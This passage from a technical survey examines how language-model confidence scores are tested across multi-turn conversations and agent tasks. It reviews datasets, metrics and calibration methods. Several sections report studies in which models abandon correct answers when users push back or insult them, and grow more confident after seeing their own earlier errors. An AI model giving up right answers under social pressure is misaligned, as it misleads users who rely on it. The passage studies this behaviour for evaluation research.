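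However, the earlier answers in the prompt are not the model's own. When Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy, they gave the model the passage, the earlier questions with their reference answers, and the new question. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) reused their code on 7,983 questions. Vashurin and colleagues describe a prompt with all the preceding questions but don't specify whose answers went with them.

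CoQA's standard procedure gives the model the reference answers to earlier questions, because later questions can depend on how the earlier ones were answered. If the original answerer had called a politician's opponent "a Republican candidate" instead of naming him, the questioner would not have gone on to ask which party he belonged to. But a model that gets the third question wrong will then see the right answer in its prompt for the fourth. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model's confidence falls after a mistake, or whether it should fall.

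CoQA's structure also affects how testers should split the data. The 7,983 questions come from 500 passages, about 16 questions each. *Generating with Confidence* drew 1,000 questions at random to tune its methods and tested on the rest, so nearly nine in ten conversations probably had questions in both sets. This overlap matters little for choosing a few settings but more for fitting a rescaling or a conformal threshold, where testers should keep each conversation entirely in one set.

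Short conversational answers are also harder to grade. In *Generating with Confidence*, the GPT-3.5 judge's grades matched human grades for 98.0% of TriviaQA answers but only 90.9% of CoQA answers, in samples of about 100 each.

### What happens when a model's own answers stay in the history

*Do not let the history haunt you* (Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020) tested a reading-comprehension model on CoQA. The model's F1 score was 76.0 when the conversation history contained reference answers and 71.6 when it contained the model's own answers. If a model's confidence stayed the same while its answers got worse in this way, the standard test, which uses reference answers, would understate its overconfidence.

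The choice of conversation history can also change which model looks better. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tested four models on QuAC, a similar dataset whose questioners could not see the passage. People also held 1,446 new conversations with the models and judged the answers.

| Model | F1 with reference answers in the history | F1 with its own answers | Accuracy in live conversations |
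|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |

GraphFlow beat BERT when both had reference answers, but did worse with its own answers and in live conversations. F1 and accuracy are on different scales, so only the models' rankings are comparable.

Replacing the reference answers with a model's own can make later questions invalid, because people wrote those questions in response to the original answers. When Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations with the model ExCorD, 23% of the questions had become invalid. In one conversation, the model failed to name a band's first song, so "it" in the next question, "How did it fare?", referred to nothing. In about a sixth of the invalid cases, or 4% of all questions, the correct answer had changed, so a confidence test would compare the model's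 confidence score with a wrong label. Software that detected and rewrote questions with unclear references found only 72% of the invalid ones.

These models are old and small by current standards, but earlier mistakes also affect newer models. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) planted wrong answers in the history as if the model had given them, then asked the same question again. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% of their performance on spatial reasoning and 40% on coding. In smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%.

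The models Nam and colleagues tested often repeated the planted error and produced a narrower range of answers. This suggests that methods that compare samples could assign too much confidence to the error, though the study did not test confidence scores. Suppose a model's 20 samples split evenly between a right and a wrong answer in a fresh conversation, but 18 of 20 give the wrong answer once it appears in the history. Self-consistency would raise the confidence in the wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.9.

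The effect varies between models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors in earlier turns rose, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this pattern, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning does not reliably protect a model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons and Nam and colleagues found it vulnerable. Testers have to run a particular model with both kinds of history to find out whether its own earlier errors affect its confidence.

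### Splitting one task across several turns

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much performance falls when a user reveals a task gradually. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of coding, database queries, tool use, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and split each into small pieces. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. They ran each instruction ten times with each of 15 models.

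Models performed 39% worse on average when an instruction was split across several messages than when they got it all at once. The splitting itself did little harm, because models kept 95% of their performance when all the pieces came in a single message. The score for their best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

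That gap makes the design attractive for testing confidence. A confidence score that reflected only the difficulty of the task would be the same in every run, while a useful one would be lower in the conversations that went wrong. The results also give clear evidence that the conversation itself affects the answer. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when all the pieces came in one message, but only 76.6 when the user revealed them gradually and then restated them all at the end. The user's last message contained the same facts in both cases, but the second followed a longer conversation that included the model's own earlier replies.

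Laban and Hayashi did not collect confidence scores, and adding them would be difficult because it is unclear what a score should predict before the model has all the facts. One of their arithmetic problems asks how long a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour will take to have 60. The last piece of the problem adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Before hearing this, a model would reasonably answer three hours, but the reference answer is five. Whether high confidence in "three hours" is a mistake depends on whether the score should predict agreement with the final answer or correctness given the facts so far. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* that the middle turns of such problems often lack the information needed to mark an answer.

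Many turns contain no answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the same method to systems that look up documents. In one set-up, the model attempted an answer in only 44.2% of its turns and asked for clarification in 40.7%. If testers score confidence only when a model chooses to answer, a model that answers early will be tested on different turns from one that waits.

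The rule for ending a conversation adds another bias. Laban and Hayashi's simulation stops as soon as an answer is right, so later attempts come only from conversations in which every earlier attempt failed. Suppose a model answers with a confidence of 0.8 in 100 conversations and is right in 80, which then end. In the other 20, it repeats its wrong answer with the same confidence after the next message. It is then right in 67% of its 120 attempts, so it looks overconfident by 13 percentage points, although its first answers were perfectly calibrated. A confidence test should run every conversation to the same point, even after a right answer.

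*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests other conversational skills, such as following an instruction from several turns earlier and staying consistent with previous replies. It has four kinds of challenge and uses a model judge with a separate marking guide for each item. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%, even though leading models had nearly perfect scores on earlier multi-turn tests. The dataset therefore provides plenty of errors for testing a confidence score. But the judge marks only the final reply, so researchers can check whether confidence is right at the end of a conversation, not how it changed over earlier turns.

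### Testing whether a model should ask or answer

Other datasets test whether a model notices that it lacks information. MediQ (2024) gives a model part of a medical case and lets it question a simulated patient before it chooses an answer. MediQ also tests several ways of using the model's confidence to decide when to stop asking, but it mainly measures the accuracy of the final answer. QuestBench (2025) consists of logic, planning and arithmetic problems that each lack one fact, and the model picks from a list the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on the arithmetic problems but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on the logic and planning problems.

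Good decisions on such tests don't show that the confidence behind them is calibrated. For example, a system might answer when its confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise ask a question. In 50 cases, its current answer has a 90% chance of being right, and in another 50, the chance is 40%.

| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the easier cases | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Confidence in the harder cases | 0.40 | 0.75 |
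| Decisions at a threshold of 0.8 | Answer 50, ask 50 | Answer 50, ask 50 |
| Average overconfidence | 0 | 22 points |
| Decisions at a threshold of 0.7 | Answer 50, ask 50 | Answer all 100 |

The two estimators lead to identical decisions at the first threshold, so testing those decisions cannot distinguish them. Estimator B's fault appears only when someone lowers the threshold or reads the numbers.

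A calibrated model can also do badly. It may correctly estimate that its answer has a 40% chance of being right but be unable to identify the missing fact, which is the skill QuestBench measures. Asking is also not always the best response to low confidence, because another question only wastes time if the patient has no more information to give. To separate calibration from skill at choosing when and what to ask, a test would have to record the model's confidence in its current best answer before each decision, then score that answer even when the model chose to ask.

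### Datasets that span many sessions

LongMemEval (2024) and LoCoMo (2024) test long-term memory. LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant, while LoCoMo's questions are based on simulated conversations between two people, of up to 35 sessions each. Both include questions that the conversations don't answer, which a model should decline. Their standard metrics measure whether answers are correct and, in some experiments, whether the system retrieved the right passages. Neither benchmark collects confidence scores, so declining to answer is the only expression of uncertainty that is scored.

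Some LongMemEval questions would suit a confidence test because a fact changes between sessions, for example when the user moves to another city. The benchmark asks each question once, after all the sessions, but a tester could ask "Where does the user live?" after each relevant session. The model should decline to answer before the user has named a city, give the first city with high confidence once they have, and lose confidence in it after the move. Because the correct answer changes at a known point, the tester could also measure for how many sessions the model keeps giving the outdated answer, and whether its confidence in that answer falls before it stops giving it.

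### What a multi-turn dataset needs

The gaps in these datasets suggest four requirements:

1. **An answer that testers can mark at every turn.** Otherwise accuracy is unknown at some turns, and there is nothing to compare confidence with. The label should reflect what the model could have known by that turn, or the test should state that it predicts the final answer instead.
2. **A confidence score at every turn.** The score should apply to the same answer that the tester marks, including when the model would rather ask a question.
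3. **A history that affects the answer.** If removing the earlier turns changes nothing, the test is a series of single questions. The history should also include the model's own replies in at least one version of the test.
4. **A known change in the evidence.** The tester should know which turns add useful information, which add none and which contradict something earlier. Only then is it clear whether a change in confidence was justified.

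Zhang and colleagues similarly say that in their own tests each turn should add relevant information, the model should give an answer at each turn that testers can mark, and confidence should rise as the conversation goes on. The last condition is right when all the evidence points the same way, but wrong when the user corrects an earlier statement, because confidence in the old answer should then fall.

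| Dataset | Markable answer at every turn | Confidence at every turn | History that affects the answer | Known change in evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, as UQ papers use it | Yes | Yes, added by the UQ papers | Yes, but with reference answers | No, the passage is there from the start |
| QuAC with the model's own answers | Mostly; 23% of questions became invalid for one model | No | Yes, including the model's mistakes | No |
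| Laban and Hayashi's split instructions | No, only when the model attempts an answer | No | Yes, including the model's mistakes | Yes |
| MultiChallenge | No, final reply only | No | Yes | No |
| MediQ | Possible, because the answer options are fixed | Only in some methods, to decide when to ask | Yes | Partly; it depends on what the model asks |
| QuestBench | No, one choice of question | No | No, there is no conversation | Yes, one missing fact |
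| LongMemEval | No, one answer after all the sessions | No | Yes | In some questions |
| LoCoMo | No, questions come after the sessions | No | Yes | No |
| 20Q, GUESS, GRACE and TrickMe | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the clues are fixed | Yes |

The four datasets in the last row, which Zhang and colleagues used, come closest. Like CoQA, they are limited because their clues were written in advance, so a wrong guess at one turn does not change what the model reads at the next. Fixed clues make estimators easy to compare because every model gets the same evidence. But a model that does well on these datasets could still become more confident in an error each time it reads its own repetition of that error.

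## Scoring confidence at every turn of a conversation

In 20Q, GUESS, GRACE and TrickMe, each turn adds a clue, and the model can answer after every one. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues used these datasets to test whether a model's confidence grows with the evidence. A few months later, a separate team led by Zhaohan Zhang tested what happens when the user applies pressure instead of giving clues (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*). Both teams used small or mid-sized open models from 2024, but other researchers have since measured how much pressure changes the answers of stronger models.

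### Adding one clue at a time

The answer is an object in 20Q and a city in GUESS, and many answers fit the first clues. Caiqi Zhang's team generated the conversations with a procedure called Hinter-Guesser, in which two language models play a game:

1. The Hinter receives a secret answer, such as Bogor in Indonesia, and gives one useful hint per turn without giving the answer away.
2. The Guesser makes its best guess and says whether other answers would also fit.
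3. The game ends when the Guesser is right and says that no other answer fits. The researchers discarded games that never reached this point.

The games cover 226 objects and 223 cities and last seven or eight turns on average. The first four hints for Bogor are that it is in Asia, is inland, has a tropical climate and is in Southeast Asia.

GRACE and TrickMe are existing sets of quiz questions whose clues become more and more specific. Each question has only one correct answer from the first clue, but the early clues require rare knowledge. One GRACE question begins with a clue about a musician's arrangement of Stravinsky and ends with one about the saxophonist behind the album *Giant Steps*. TrickMe's question writers chose clues that would mislead a question-answering system but that people could still solve.

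Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion) then received the recorded clues and answered after each one. The researchers tested several common estimators and a new one, P(Sufficient). P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is true. P(Sufficient) is the same probability when the question is whether the clues so far are enough to conclude that this must be the answer.

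InfoECE measures calibration by grouping answers according to how far the conversation has gone. A turn's position is its number divided by the total number of turns, so turn 4 of 8 is at 0.5. With B groups of positions, the formula is:

InfoECE = (1/B) × sum over groups of |accuracy in group − mean confidence in group|

Kendall's tau (τ) measures whether confidence rises during a conversation by comparing every pair of turns:

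τ = (pairs in which the later turn has higher confidence − pairs in which it has lower confidence) / all pairs

Confidence scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 form six pairs, three rising and three tied, so τ is 0.5. A score that never falls can therefore have a low τ if it takes only a few distinct values, as stated confidence usually does.

The table gives InfoECE in percentage points, followed by τ, for Llama 3.1 70B.

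| Estimator | 20Q | GUESS | GRACE | TrickMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 59.63; 0.18 | 65.52; 0.17 | 39.06; 0.47 | 47.47; 0.44 |
| Self-consistency | 32.99; 0.29 | 56.88; 0.03 | 15.91; 0.41 | 19.90; 0.38 |
| P(True) | 67.82; 0.41 | 79.97; 0.03 | 37.04; 0.59 | 35.62; 0.64 |
| P(Sufficient) | 13.05; 0.48 | 5.27; 0.82 | 11.52; 0.67 | 23.16; 0.71 |

P(Sufficient) was clearly the best method for this model, but its advantage only partly held for the other three. On 20Q, its InfoECE with those models was 37 to 46 points. Across all 16 combinations of model and dataset, P(Sufficient) had the lowest InfoECE in nine and self-consistency in five. The study also tested stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning, but the published InfoECE of 96 points for this method on GRACE is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 48%, because a model that was 100% confident in every answer would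 score only about 52.

### What a turn counter would score

InfoECE compares each group's mean confidence with its accuracy, so errors within a group can cancel out. If a group contains one wrong answer with a confidence of 1 and one right answer with a confidence of 0, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5. The gap is then zero, even though both confidences are as far off as possible. Ordinary ECE, which groups answers by confidence, would be 1 for these two answers.

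Kendall's tau has a different weakness, in that it gives a perfect score of 1 to a counter that ignores the clues and reports the turn number divided by the length of the conversation as its confidence. If average accuracy rises with every clue, a counter that instead reports the average accuracy at each position keeps its tau of 1 and also gets an InfoECE of 0. Computing AUROC among answers at the same position would reveal the problem, because the counter gives those answers the same confidence and so scores 0.50.

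Giving every answer a confidence score of zero would have done well on GUESS. The InfoECE would roughly equal the model's accuracy, which was between 13% and 19%. For three of the four models, that is lower than the error of any tested estimator. Low accuracy also favors P(Sufficient), which is meant to stay low until the clues determine the answer. If the clues leave four equally likely cities, a guess has a 25% chance of being right, but the correct reply to the P(Sufficient) question is "no". A perfect P(Sufficient) score would therefore be underconfident for much of the conversation.

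Confidence should sometimes fall as clues arrive. Suppose a model gives one city a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each. If the next clue rules out the favorite, the model's confidence in its top answer should fall to 0.33. If the clue confirms the favorite, confidence should rise to 1. The average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8. Useful clues therefore raise confidence on average, but an ideal reasoner would still have a τ below 1 in some conversations.

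Keeping only the successful games can also hide overconfidence. In those games, the clues always end up pointing clearly to the right answer, at least for the Guesser, so rising confidence usually looks justified. Suppose 60 of 100 games succeed, and a model's final answers are right in 90% of those and 30% of the rest. If its confidence is 0.9 in every game, it looks perfectly calibrated on the kept games but is overconfident by 24 percentage points across all 100. Real users sometimes give clues that never make the answer clear, and these datasets can't test whether confidence stays low when that happens.

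### Turns that add no information

Caiqi Zhang's team also checked whether confidence depends on the hints or just on the number of turns. They replaced the latest hint with a placebo, an uninformative question and answer such as "Are there roads in the city?" and "Yes". Ideally, confidence would rise after a real hint and stay the same after a placebo. The table shows average confidence on GUESS, in percent.

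| Model and estimator | Before the hint | After a placebo | After the real hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, P(Sufficient) | 14.3 | 3.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen 72B, P(Sufficient) | 65.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama 8B, P(True) | 73.6 | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen 72B, P(True) | 52.0 | 66.6 | 81.3 |
| Llama 70B, self-consistency | 52.4 | 53.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 72B, self-consistency | 70.5 | 70.3 | 81.9 |

P(True) sometimes rose just because the conversation got longer. With Llama 8B, it rose slightly more after the placebo than after the real hint. The researchers consider P(Sufficient) the most robust method because it often fell after a placebo. But a placebo leaves the evidence unchanged, so a drop from 14% to 3% is also an error, though a more cautious one than a rise. With Qwen 72B, P(Sufficient) fell by about the same amount after real hints as after placebos. In the two larger models on GUESS, self-consistency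 came closest to the ideal.

Across all models and methods on 20Q and GUESS, real hints changed confidence by a statistically significant amount in 27 of 40 comparisons, and placebos did so in 18. A placebo is still one of the most useful controls for a multi-turn test, because a confidence score that only tracks the number of turns would fail it.

### The same clues in a single message

Caiqi Zhang's team also replaced the conversation with a one-turn summary of the same clues, and accuracy changed little. On 20Q, it rose from 25.0% to 27.2% for Llama 8B and fell from 33.9% to 32.3% for Llama 70B. Laban and Hayashi, by contrast, found large losses when users revealed a task gradually. Zhang's team suggests that guessing from clues needs less complicated reasoning than the arithmetic in that study. The studies also differ in that the clues recorded by Zhang's team never contain the model's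 own earlier guesses.

Confidence changed much more than accuracy. Average P(Sufficient) on 20Q fell from 63% to 13% for Qwen 7B and from 35% to 15% for Llama 70B, although the summary was meant to keep the same facts. Stated confidence on GUESS rose from 81% to 88% for Llama 70B. A threshold chosen for one format could therefore give very different results in the other.

The effect of summaries on calibration is less clear. The study's appendix reports that summaries improved P(Sufficient) in larger models and made it worse in smaller ones. For Llama 70B on 20Q, the reported InfoECE with summaries is 9.81 points. But average confidence was 15% and accuracy was 32%, so InfoECE should be at least about 17 points. The appendix's multi-turn figures for the two Llama models also conflict with the main results, and would fit much better if the two models' labels were swapped. If the labels are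 wrong, summaries helped the smaller Llama model and hurt the larger one, which is the opposite of the stated conclusion.

### When the user pushes back

Zhaohan Zhang's team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in conversations with a user who doubts the model's answer. The model first answers a question from TriviaQA, SciQ or Natural Questions in at most four words. The user then replies with a message drawn at random from eight types, which include "Are you certain about that?", an appeal to what most people think, an insult and a suggestion of another answer. Conversations last up to five turns.

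The study introduces two metrics. ECE@T is ECE computed only on the answers at turn T, while ECE@D pools the answers from every turn. The study also proves that a score calibrated at each turn is calibrated overall, but a score calibrated overall may still be miscalibrated at individual turns. For example, suppose every answer has a confidence of 0.8, and 90% of answers are right at turn one and 70% at turn two. With equal numbers of answers at each turn, ECE@D is 0, while ECE@1 and ECE@2 are both 10 percentage points.

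The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, in percentage points. Sequence likelihood is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

| Method | ECE@1 | ECE@2 | ECE@D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 6.43 | 26.41 | 9.36 |
| Self-consistency | 19.77 | 28.10 | 25.52 |
| Stated confidence | 21.96 | 41.72 | 25.89 |
| P(True) | 22.87 | 32.47 | 23.29 |
| DCal | 6.60 | 21.29 | 8.36 |
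| MTCal | 5.04 | 2.31 | 3.29 |

A single challenge from the user made sequence likelihood badly overconfident. This barely shows in ECE@D, which is a good reason to report each turn separately. Calibration also got worse in the other models. Averaged over the methods, ECE rose by about 10 points for Llama and Qwen but only 3 for Gemma. Across the three datasets, the answer had changed from right to wrong in 24% of the Llama conversations in which likelihood rose.

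The team's remedy, MTCal, is a small neural network that computes a confidence score from the model's internal activations. ECE is unsuitable as a training target because small changes in confidence can move answers between bins. The team therefore grouped the training answers by turn and sequence likelihood and trained the network to predict each group's accuracy.

DCal is the fairest comparison for MTCal because it uses the same kind of network and the same conversations, but is trained to reduce ECE@D. Its error still tripled at turn two, so much of MTCal's benefit comes from treating each turn separately. When MTCal was trained on TriviaQA and tested on the other two datasets, its error rose only slightly. That test changed the questions but kept the same types of pushback, so it does not show how well MTCal would work with users who push back in other ways.

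Like ordinary ECE, ECE@T can't show whether MTCal identifies the wrong answers, because a lookup table with the average accuracy for each turn would score about 0. The study reports no AUROC, but it does report Brier scores over all turns, which were 0.222 for sequence likelihood and 0.200 for MTCal, a much smaller improvement than in ECE@2. MTCal needs access to a model's activations, so outside developers can't use it with most commercial models.

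### Why removing the history helps

In another experiment, the researchers computed the likelihood of each turn's answer as a reply to the original question alone, without the rest of the conversation. For Llama 8B, this lowered ECE at turn two from 26.41 points to 8.13, and ECE stayed below 10 through turn five. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the two versions should be identical at turn one but scored 7.56 and 6.43. That difference of about one point is small compared with the 18-point difference at turn two.

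Both versions used answers from the same kind of conversation, so the higher error at turn two probably comes from how the history changes the score. Once an answer appears in the conversation, the model is more likely to repeat the same words, whether the answer is right or wrong and whether it came from the model or the user. The original question doesn't contain the answer, so scoring against that question alone is more likely to give a low score to a wrong answer that the model adopted under pressure.

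*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of a model's own earlier answer. Gemma 3 12B chose which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave a final answer with its first one either visible or hidden. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first one and in 32.5% when it could not. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it, even when the prompt added no new information.

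Scoring answers without the conversation history is a remedy that needs no training, but it only makes sense when the later turns contain no evidence. On GUESS, it would mean judging whether "Bogor" is a likely city without any of the hints.

### Who is left in the later turns

Zhaohan Zhang's team ended each conversation as soon as the model changed its first answer because, they argue, continuing would no longer measure confidence in the same belief. But turn three therefore includes only conversations in which the model resisted the first challenge, and turn four only those in which it resisted two.

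Suppose a model answers 100 questions and never changes its answer on 60 of them, 54 of which it gets right. On the other 40, it changes its answer at the first challenge: 16 answers go from right to wrong, 4 go from wrong to right, and 20 stay wrong. Accuracy is 70% at turn one and 58% at turn two. Turn three includes only the 60 answers that never change, so accuracy rises to 90%, although no answer has improved. A constant confidence of 0.7 would be overconfident by 12 points at turn two and underconfident by 20 at turn three. Such errors in opposite directions may partly explain why ECE@D was so low for sequence likelihood.

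The rise from 6.43 to 26.41 is not affected, because every conversation reaches turn two. Results for later turns describe the answers the model refused to give up. They are still useful, since surviving a challenge can be a sign that an answer is right. In one example from the study, MTCal's confidence in "Henry IV" as the first Lancastrian king rose from 0.65 to 0.75 while the model kept that answer through two challenges, then dropped to 0.44 when the model named someone else.

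### How often stronger models give way

Zhaohan Zhang's team modeled their challenges on those in *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025). That study challenged six models from 2024 eight times per question, continuing even after a model had changed its answer. Its dataset, MT-Consistency, has 700 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time at first and 71% on average after the challenges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell further, from 85% to an average of 63%.

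The study also introduced position-weighted consistency, which gives early rounds more weight. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer in round i is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is:

s₀ + γs₁ + γ²s₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 0.5

Because γ is below 0.5, each round counts for more than all the later rounds together. With γ = 0.4, a model that is wrong only in round one loses 0.40, while a model that is wrong in every round except the first loses 0.27. Researchers who care about whether the model's final answer is correct should therefore also report accuracy in the last round.

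GPT-4o's confidence and accuracy fell together in these tests, so the researchers added its confidence scores to the conversation, and its average accuracy after the challenges rose to 75%. The finding did not carry over to newer models. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) ran similar tests on nine reasoning models and found that confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.57. The scores averaged 93.5% and varied little. GPT-5.1 did slightly better with random confidence scores than with its own, although accuracy was between 98% and 99% in every version. The analysis of how confidence relates to changed answers covers 579 cases, about as many as GPT-5.1 alone got right at first, so it may not describe all nine models.

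Most of the nine models resisted pressure better than GPT-4o, but they differed widely. Claude 4.5 gave at least one later wrong answer in 52% of the conversations it began with a right answer, compared with 40% for DeepSeek-R1, 13% for GPT-5.2 and 5% for gpt-oss-120b. In every model, the most common pattern was to recover after two or more wrong rounds, so a test that stopped at the first change would miss many recoveries.

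The wording of the challenge also matters. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 difficult reasoning and mathematics questions and challenged each answer in two separate ways. The table shows how many answers were right.

| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
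| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 changed half of its correct answers after a mild question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed most of its correct answers after a flat contradiction. A test using only one of these messages would rank the two models in the opposite order from a test using only the other. GPT-5.2 was much steadier in the multiple-choice study, which suggests that results also depend on the task.

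Saadat and Nemzer also asked models to state their confidence in their first answer, from 1 to 100. They added this number to the model's total if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 69.0, which they interpret as good calibration. But a model with Gemini's accuracy of 84.5% would also average 69.0 by stating 100 every time, so Gemini's score mostly reflects its accuracy. Always stating 100 would give GPT-5.2 a score of 33 and Claude 31, below their actual scores of 42.7 and 39.4. The study did not ask for confidence after the challenges, so it can't show whether a model that gave in to them also became less sure.

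### Four confidence scores, one conversation

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured several confidence scores on the same conversations. Qwen2.5 7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions, and the user then disagreed and named a plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44% on the 195 questions with usable scores.

| Score | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
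| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Linear probe of activations, trained on first answers only | 0.118 | 0.260 | 0.848 | 0.649 |

Pushback made calibration better, worse or hardly different, depending on the confidence score. The improvement in the calibration of stated confidence is misleading, because average stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10 and stayed about 0.3 below accuracy. P(True) held up best here, but its ECE rose by seven points for the same model and dataset in tests by Zhaohan Zhang's team, so its advantage may depend on how the user pushes back.

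The last row helps explain MTCal's results. Tran's linear probe, which computes confidence from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, was trained only on first answers and became much less reliable after the pushback. MTCal's training also included later turns. Activations can therefore support a good confidence score in a conversation, but probably only if the training data include similar conversations.

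Most of Tran's analysis was exploratory, and two preregistered hypotheses failed. The exact pattern in the table comes from one model; the scores also conflicted in four others, but in different ways.

### Telling evidence from pressure

Together, the studies by the two Zhang teams require a confidence score to rise with real evidence but not change under pressure alone. A method that passes one test can easily fail the other as a result. A turn counter gets a perfect τ on the clue datasets, but it also rises with every challenge. Likelihood computed without the history isn't affected by pressure or by the clues.

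A user who suggests an answer falls between the two cases, because the right response depends on how reliable the user is. Kumaran and colleagues made this measurable by telling the model how often an adviser was right. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 in one of two options, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the first option should become:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

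If the adviser agrees, it should rise to 0.90. The models gave opposing advice more weight than this ideal, and more than they gave supporting advice. *Who Flips?* (2026) instead challenges seven leading models with a coherent argument for a wrong option, without any social pressure, so the model has to judge the argument itself.

Ordinary users don't say how accurate they are, and models seem to be poor at judging it. In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5 7B initially gave 119 right answers and 81 wrong ones. The model corrected 70% of its errors when the user named the right answer, but it also abandoned 65% of its right answers when the user named a wrong one. When the user said "I think that's wrong" without naming an alternative, the model changed 71 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12 errors. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar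 imbalance in two small models, which responded to pushback by giving up about 42% of their right answers and correcting only 12–14% of their wrong ones.

A test would reward a model for ignoring every suggestion if all of them were wrong, or for accepting every suggestion if all of them were right. With equal numbers of each, a model that accepted every suggestion would have 50% accuracy, and its confidence would be useful only if it were higher after right suggestions than after wrong ones.

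## Scoring confidence over an agent's whole task

In the conversations above, the model usually answered at every turn and a tester could mark each answer, but an agent's task usually gets a single mark at the end. An airline agent asked to move a passenger to an earlier flight might ask for the booking number, look up the reservation, search for flights, read out the options and change the booking. If the passenger ends up on the wrong flight, the task has failed, even if four of those five actions were right.

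A confidence score for the whole task also has to account for text that the agent didn't write. Much of a trajectory consists of customers' replies and search results, which may be misleading, and the agent's token probabilities for its own actions don't measure that risk. Uncertainty at one step isn't always a bad sign either, because an agent can ask a question, check a result or undo a mistake.

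### Tasks with a simulated customer

Much of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another plays the customer. It has 114 retail tasks (such as exchanging a delivered order), 114 telecom tasks (such as fixing a phone's mobile data), and 50 airline tasks. The agent must follow a company policy and can use tools that read or change a database.

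*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) explains that a program marks retail and airline tasks by comparing the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The agent passes only if the two match exactly. Telecom tasks pass if the final state of the simulated environment meets a list of conditions. Some tasks have extra checks. On 40 retail tasks, for example, GPT-4.1 reads the transcript and decides whether the agent met requirements stated in words.

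BFCL-v4, the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether models call the right tools with the right inputs. Its multi-turn part has 200 tasks, and a program checks the tool calls and final response against each task's constraints.

Because programs do most of this marking, the labels largely avoid the length bias that affects marks for single answers. But a simulated customer can cause a failure, for example by giving a wrong detail, and the failure still counts against the agent.

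### Why step scores can't simply be multiplied

Lin and colleagues show that multiplying an agent's confidence at each step can give a miscalibrated confidence for the whole task, even when the confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and one toss of a fair coin decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated at each step. The product is 0.25, although the whole task succeeds half the time.

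- If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time.
- If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds.

The step scores are identical in the two cases, so no calculation from those scores alone can tell them apart. What is missing is the correlation between the steps, ρ. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

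With both probabilities at 0.5, this gives 0.5 when ρ is 1, 0.25 when ρ is 0, and 0 when ρ is −1.

The example assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which isn't true of an agent that can retry a failed search. It also judges each step by its own immediate goal. A tester could instead count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterwards. Under that definition, the first step in the second case would always fail, and a confidence of 0.5 would no longer be calibrated. This removes the problem, but nobody can observe during a task whether success is still possible.

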